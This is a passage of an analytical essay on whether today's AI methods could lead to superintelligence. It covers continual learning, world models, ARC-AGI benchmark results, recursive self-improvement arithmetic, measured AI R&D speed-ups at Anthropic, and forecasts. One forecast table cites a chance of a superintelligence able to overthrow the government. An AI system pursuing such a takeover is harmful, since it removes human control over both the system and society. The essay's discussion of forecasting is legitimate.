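A unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.6 scores 0.5, while a dead unit scores 0. At each training step, the algorithm replaces a very small share of the lowest-scoring units. Each replacement gets random incoming weights, so it may detect something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not change the network's output at first. New units therefore start with a score of zero, so the algorithm exempts them from replacement for a while. If a layer has 500 units and the replacement rate is 1 in 10,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one unit every 20 steps.

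With this addition, the network continued to learn new pairs of objects about as well as it had at the start. The experiments are strong evidence that developers can prevent loss of plasticity in networks of this size, but weaker evidence for Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable too. This is because the researchers tested the ImageNet networks only on the pair they were learning, and the network that learned 100 kinds of object kept training on the old ones.

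Reducing one of these two problems can also worsen the other, because a network that changes easily can easily overwrite old skills. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes this as a trade-off that existing networks cannot yet manage well. It shows that deep networks whose units only add and scale their inputs don't lose plasticity, but they can represent only straight-line relations. The paper therefore proposes units that output both the sine and the cosine of their input. At any point, at least one of these curves is close to a straight line, so the network stays easy to train but can also represent curved relations.

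Some evidence suggests that language models have a similar problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared two versions of a model with one billion parameters. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after fine-tuning than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

### Remedies for language models

The most widely used remedy gives the model a better memory without changing its weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol played puzzle games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move. The other turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version when the context window fills up. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had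 got past the first level under the benchmark's official conditions.

An agent can also write its own notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that plays the same kind of game and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. When its context window fills up, it starts a new one and reads the files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

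Other researchers do change the weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues kept training a model to predict the next token as it read a document, which stored a compressed version of the text in some of its weights. With 3 billion parameters, the model predicted long texts as well as a standard model that can look back at every earlier token, and ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens. But it was far worse at recalling exact details from the text. It also starts each new document with its original weights, so it doesn't keep what it learned from the previous one.

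Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates. The parts that update quickly absorb new information, while those that update slowly preserve older knowledge. Their model Hope, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged about 57% on ordinary benchmarks of language and common sense, compared with 52% for a standard network of the same size. However, a model can do well on these benchmarks without learning anything after release.

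In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues addressed forgetting more directly. They used one copy of a model as the teacher and put a worked example in its context window. A second copy, the student, wrote its own answers without the example and learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. Because the student trains on text it would already write, the training is less likely to change the rest of its behaviour. On science questions, this method scored 70.2%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also lost much of its general ability, which the self-distilled model kept.

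In late 2026, developers still normally freeze a model's weights before release, although Genewein and colleagues classify continual learning as an extension of the current paradigm.

If superintelligence is defined only by performance, it's not clear that it requires continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. A copy of a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion tokens in a year, or 1,600 times as many as fit in a context window of a million tokens. To do a research field's work, the system would have to decide what to keep. Human researchers can't read or remember everything their colleagues produce either, so they rely on papers, textbooks and specialisation. A collection of models could do something similar, and developers could train a new version on the best results every few months. Written notes help least with skills that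 people learn mainly through practice, such as judging which line of research will work out.

Under a definition based on learning, fixed weights are a more serious obstacle. Silver wants a system that never stops learning, and one with fixed weights can do so only through its notes. Such a system might fit Sutskever's description of a fast learner if it could master any new job from what it reads and writes down, but nobody has shown this for jobs that take people months to learn.

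### World models and LeCun's programme

Yann LeCun argues that text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world works. He calculates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry about 2 million bytes a second. In 2024, he estimated that a large language model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person well over 100,000 years to read. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and he attributes this to the teenager already having a model of how objects move.

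Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is a condensed record of what people noticed. People who are blind from birth also become as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun's more important argument is about what a system should predict. A video contains many details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and a network trained to predict each pixel uses much of its capacity on them.

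LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, converts what the system observes now, x, into a short list of numbers that represents the state of the scene. It does the same for a later observation, y. A predictor, P, then tries to predict the later state from the earlier one and any action, a, that the system took. Training reduces

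|P(E(x), a) − E(y)|²

Suppose a ball rolls past a tree. The encoder can represent the ball's position and speed and omit the leaves, because the network never has to redraw the scene. But the encoder could omit the ball too. If it gave every scene the same list of numbers, the prediction would always be perfect but the system would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. Some versions prevent this by computing E(y) with a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow the first's and are not trained directly. In LeJEPA (2025), LeCun and Randall Balestriero instead penalise the encoder if the states it produces are not spread out in a particular way.

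Meta's V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) is the best-known test of the idea. The company trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to teach it the effects of actions. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the picture. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. For these tasks, however, researchers also had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

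An earlier version, V-JEPA, could also tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes while hidden behind a screen. It was right 98% of the time on one such test, while language models that could process video did little better than guessing. Those language models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

LeCun's critics can point to progress with the methods he rejects. In August 2025, DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates video frame by frame, produced scenes that stayed largely consistent while a user explored them for a few minutes. Language models have also learned to build explicit world models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in September 2026 the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down as logical statements, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state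 of play. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that writes a program to imitate the game, checks the program against what it has observed, and plans with it. Tycho scored 100% on the benchmark's public games.

This shows that training that includes a lot of text can produce a usable world model, at least of small worlds with exact rules. It doesn't refute LeCun, whose argument is mainly about continuous, noisy surroundings such as a kitchen, where no short program describes what will happen. But V-JEPA 2 doesn't show that language models need his architecture, since its results concern moving objects, not science, software or law. AAAI's chapter on AI with bodies raises a problem for both approaches by arguing that an agent can't learn how to act from text or video alone, although it doesn't consider a body strictly necessary. Meta's use of 62 hours of robot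 recordings suggests that a system that has watched a lot of video may need only a little experience of acting.

If language models remained bad at predicting physical events, they would not be superintelligent under most performance definitions, because engineering, medicine and much of science depend on such predictions. A weakness limited to controlling a robot's hands would matter less, since most definitions leave out physical work and a system can use simulators as tools. Under a learner definition, either weakness would be an obstacle, because a learner with a poor world model can't predict the results of its actions and has to try many more of them.

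### Learning from few examples

A person who hears 30,000 words a day hears about 220 million by age 20. A model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens has processed roughly 50,000 times as many words. In pretraining, each example changes the weights only slightly, so a network usually needs many examples to learn a new pattern. Sutskever argued in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that this is a more basic problem than a shortage of data.

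The ARC-AGI benchmarks test how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. For example, a puzzle might show three pairs of grids in which the second grid matches the first except that the largest shape has turned red. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

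Larger pretraining runs alone made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 solved about 10% of the puzzles, while a preview of o3, a successor to the reasoning model o1, had already solved 76%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best models nearly matched people on ARC-AGI-1 but used roughly 20 to 40 times as much effort as people did.

Systems took only a little longer to score highly on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 competition was 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. One entrant reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard with a network of only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, so a system can solve some of these puzzles without first learning from large amounts of text.

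ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The system isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan. People can solve every game. The scoring rewards using fewer actions. At launch, a level's score was the square of the ratio of human actions to machine actions, so a system that took 100 actions where a person took 10 earned 1%.

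The foundation behind the benchmark studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and repeatedly found the same kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In April, when the top models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported, and such an improvement came within five months.

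| Model | Date of result | Standard conditions | With the provider's memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Under standard conditions, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider's system also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to this software. The software does account for the last 37 points, but the objection is weak as an answer to what current methods can do, because those methods include memory and other scaffolding. The software also only gives the model access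 to its own earlier thoughts, which a human player has too. And GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% under standard conditions is already much higher than the scores from the spring.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. Under standard conditions, more thinking per move reduced the cost because the model needed fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for $48,090 at its medium setting and 62.7% for $26,098 at its maximum setting.

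These results show that a model with fixed weights can learn a small, unfamiliar task from about as little experience as a person needs. But they count only the actions in the game, not the trillions of tokens and the reinforcement learning used to train the model beforehand, so they don't show that it acquired this general ability efficiently. The games are also short and have exact rules, whereas a new manager may wait months for ambiguous evidence about a single decision. The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

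Under a performance definition, slow learning in training does not prevent superintelligence on tasks for which developers can supply enough data or practice beforehand. It is an obstacle when examples are scarce and practice is expensive, as with a rare disease or a new kind of reactor, and a definition that covers virtually all tasks includes many such cases. Under a learner definition, the criterion is how efficiently a system learns. By that standard, the ARC-AGI-3 scores are more impressive than a high exam score, but a mind that could learn every job would have to be just as efficient over months of work.

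### The case that scale is enough

Leaders of AI companies have long been more optimistic than the respondents to the 2025 survey. In the month the survey came out, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". Amodei explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with Patel. Since 2017 he has believed that progress depends mainly on a few ingredients, such as computation, large amounts of varied data, long enough training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He thinks clever new techniques matter much less.

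According to Amodei, RL is now developing as pretraining did. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly. Later models, trained on a broad sample of the internet, could do tasks that nobody had trained them for. He expects RL on a wide enough range of tasks to have the same effect.

This gives him an answer to each complaint. Like Karpathy, he compares pretraining partly with evolution, which would explain why a model needs far more text than a person. Once trained, the model can learn quickly from its context window, and a million tokens is as much text as a person might read in days or weeks. He regards longer windows as mainly an engineering problem. Continual learning may therefore be unnecessary, and if it is needed, he thinks developers will probably achieve it within a few years.

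The growth of computing supports this view. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains in hardware (1.5-fold), spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold) to get about 11-fold, which they round down to tenfold. If these trends last until the end of the decade, developers will have about 1,000 times today's effective computation, and could use part of it to run more copies of their systems. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would together be superintelligent. They think the main question may be whether scaling can continue for long enough.

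That argument assumes a human-level system to copy, so it can't show that scaling will close the gaps between today's systems and that level. Prediction also improves slowly with scale. If the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured still held, 1,000 times the computation would reduce the loss by only about 29%. Genewein and colleagues themselves point out that brute-force search with more computation fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

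The history of ARC-AGI is better explained by a combination of scale and modest additions than by scale alone or a new paradigm. The models that succeeded where GPT-4.5 had failed also had RL, long reasoning and better memory, and developers did not have to abandon the language model to add them. Frieder's agent, which ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card, scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. He attributes this result to many complementary design and training choices. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had similarly concluded in March 2026 that neither scaling nor new mechanisms would be enough alone.

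Amodei could count these additions as ordinary engineering, while a critic could count them as the missing ideas. Genewein and colleagues' distinction is more useful here because it depends on whether developers can add something to existing models. They can clearly add written memory, and probably self-distillation. LeCun's architecture would qualify if it became a component of a language model, but not if it replaced one. The critics' case is now strongest for learning that has to last for months in settings where nobody can write down the rules. Short games can't test this kind of learning.

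## Whether AI research done by AI could supply what is missing

The gaps in present systems would matter less if those systems could work out how to close them. A language model that can't keep learning over months on the job might still help invent a training method that lets its successor do so. Today's methods would then lead to superintelligence without reaching it themselves. This argument has become stronger in 2026 because AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it.

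The idea comes from Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity is also better at designing machines. The modern version, recursive self-improvement, can start earlier, since the AI only has to be good at AI research. The argument has three premises:

1. AI can do the research that matters, including finding any method that is now missing.
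2. Better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down as they get harder.
3. The other things that research needs, such as experiments, chips and reliable measures of progress, do not hold it back.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of self-improvement. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors. They can produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. They can also divide work among more specialised members of a group and use the time saved to improve further. Weak versions of these, in which people still do much of the work, arguably exist already.

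### How improvement could compound

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the second premise as the key issue and calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A simple model shows why it matters. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research per month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

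If r is 2, efficiency doubles each time total research grows by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the systems work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. If r is 2/3, each doubling takes 2.83 times as much work as the last and 1.41 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

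| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Third | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 33.9 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| All five | 33.7 | 134.9 |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 41 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before that and follows an S-shaped curve. The value of r could start above 1 and fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. If r is below 1, progress can still be fast while companies keep adding chips, but software progress does not accelerate by itself.

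### Effective compute and harder research

Research tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They ask how long it would take to increase the number of artificial researchers by the same factor.

Their answer uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional hardware and grows roughly 10-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about 1.3 years (log₁₀ 18). A company willing to take chips from other work could get the same increase within hours.

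The comparison is a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns must stop AI research soon, because the chip industry took decades to expand its research effort that much. But part of the tenfold growth comes from hardware spending that rises 2.5-fold each year. With constant spending, the growth is 1.5 × 3, or 4.5-fold, and an 18-fold increase takes about 1.9 years. The threefold gain from algorithms is itself a product of research, so the calculation assumes that research will keep producing such gains. And the 18-fold increase only kept chips improving at a steady rate, so faster improvement would have taken more.

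The calculation also covers only the thinking in research. Artificial researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models, and the chips that run the researchers can't run the experiments at the same time. Companies need years to build chip factories. Robots can move only so fast, and the length of a drug trial depends on how quickly the disease progresses. Genewein and colleagues add that self-improvement could stall if nobody can judge work that is better than their own, the evaluation problem that also limits reinforcement learning.

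### Choosing experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, a researcher who needs fewer of them helps as much as extra chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, the model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, runs the experiments on a single chip. The model can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

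Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same problems, coding agent and limits as the models, with at least two experts per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

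The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. The margin by which a model ends up beating a naive solution, regardless of the time taken, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The two results are compatible. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 reaches the expert's final score after about 17 hours instead of 40, but may improve only slightly in the remaining 23. Models have therefore become much faster at matching a good expert, while their ability to do better than one has improved more slowly.

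Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality into four classes, from routine tuning to inventions with a component that did not exist in the literature. They found no inventions, but the human experts did not invent anything either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were routine tuning, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed a published method. The results therefore seem to be only limited evidence against the first premise, because they show more about what people and models do with 40 hours of chip time than about whether models could invent a new learning method.

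The problems also had quick and reliable scores, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the human experts in the comparison could see their scores.

### Choosing problems

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to work on. Other tests measure whether models can tell which research is worth doing, and the results are much less impressive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions after discussing their disagreements. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Random guessing on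 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance.

TASTE measures agreement with people, who may be wrong, whereas TasteVal measures agreement with experimental results. Still, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar contrast in another field when it compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

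This weakness may not matter much for supplying what present systems lack, because people have already chosen the questions. Researchers have for years named continual learning, world models and learning from few examples as missing abilities, and could assign these problems to AI systems. Giving the systems a good score to aim for is harder. A test of whether a system keeps learning over six months in a job takes six months, unless somebody finds a short test that predicts the result. Models have improved fastest on problems where such a test already exists.

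### Estimates of the threshold

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into two existing forecasting models. One, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In this model, software progress sustains itself if each additional point raises effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9%, but did not count improvements in the choice of experiments. TasteVal suggests that each point makes experimental computing about 16% more productive.

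When this is taken into account, progress would sustain itself over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI does all the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. So automating most of AI research may have a far smaller effect than automating all of it.

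The second forecasting model comes from the AI Futures Project. With the TasteVal trend, its probability that better research judgement alone would produce ever faster progress rises from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because the calculations assume that a trend measured on one chip also holds for experiments on many thousands of chips.

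### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

Tests with a single chip can't show whether AI is speeding up a real company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

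Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

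METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

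A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. First, models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must be improving three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Second, finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and progress is proportional to √(labour × experiments), then labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about tenfold.

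Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up, which fits but is weak support, because people are bad at judging speed-ups. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the company had framed the questions.

The speed-up is also hard to infer from output. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to do so using the amount of code Anthropic produces. A reader commenting on his analysis considered a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and whose other work is a strict bottleneck. However fast coding becomes, this researcher can't produce more than twice as much useful code. A larger increase would mean either that AI has sped up the other work too or that much of the code has little value.

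Other figures measure how much AI the companies use. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that coding agent use among the top tenth of users at OpenAI, ranked among its researchers, rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that the companies find AI useful, but they don't measure how much faster the companies are making discoveries.

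The evidence supports the view that AI is now speeding up AI research substantially, but it is weaker evidence that the acceleration will compound. By Cotra's estimate, roughly ten times the labour has produced twice the progress, so shortages of other inputs and harder problems already absorb most of the gain. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the rate of progress may stay at double its earlier level, and a single year of data can't establish whether r is above 1.

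### Many copies as an alternative to new methods

Another route to superintelligence, which requires no new learning method, is to have a very large number of human-level systems work together. Genewein and colleagues think this might succeed even if the abstraction barrier keeps each system at the human level.

Falling computing costs make large numbers of AI copies plausible. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the money that pays for one copy today would pay for 4⁶, or about 4,000, in six years. Copies can also exchange information faster than employees can, and one central system could communicate with every copy directly, so the group would need fewer layers of management.

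Human organisations benefit from both the number and the variety of their people. Copying a model provides number much more easily than variety. If all the copies share a misconception, taking a vote among a thousand of them won't correct it. Developers can give copies different instructions, but Genewein and colleagues describe the specialisation in today's groups of models as often superficial, and treat it as an open question whether near-identical models can achieve more together than their number would suggest. One solution would be to train the copies on different work, but this again requires lasting learning.

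Steps that must be done in order also limit how much a group can gain from its size. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a superintelligence to do ten years of expert work in about one year. If more than a tenth of those ten years goes to steps that must happen one after another at a fixed pace, such as drug trials, no number of copies can meet that standard.

Reaching superintelligence by combining many copies of an AI depends on first having an AI at the human level. If one copy can't master a job over several months, many copies together might not be able to either, although they could probably do a great deal of work that divides into shorter tasks. Collectives and recursive self-improvement could therefore support each other, with large groups of limited systems doing the research that removes their limits.

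### Forecasts and the premises behind them

Prominent forecasts from November 2026 differ partly because they concern different events. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, which is the source of some of these forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the forecast by Christiano, an alignment researcher.

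| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

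Patel calls the last of these events superintelligence. This is a lower standard than most definitions set. Good and Bostrom required a machine that far exceeds the most capable people, although a large group of systems that meet Patel's standard might also meet theirs.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The new forecast depends on AI research resembling the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as prove them, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, so a machine that only solves well-defined problems is worth more to them than to mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ideas were already known.

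In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic abilities for learning on the job and are less productive as a result. He also rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work. These claims are consistent with his view of recursive self-improvement if a system with those weaknesses can still do AI research. The transformer example supports that possibility to some extent, but it relies on hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many other ideas to combine, and would have had to test them to find out which worked at a large scale.

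Erdil's probability is lower mainly because he doubts the third premise. In 2025 he argued that progress in AI depends heavily on computing power and data as well as ideas, so automated researchers would soon be waiting for experiments. If so, the speed of chip production matters more than the number of researchers. He and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their estimates is not huge, and that even at the lower estimate a serious plan is needed.

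In 2014, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam set out a sceptical argument that depends on the second premise. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as that team, and so less intelligent than the AI itself. The weakness of this example is that the AI could look for improvements to its own design instead of starting from nothing. But it shows that the result depends on an exponent nobody has measured. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with Naam about the likely outcome, but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, because it depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

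Faster revenue growth could also be a sign that AI progress is accelerating, if revenue reflects what the systems can do. But companies' combined revenue can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.
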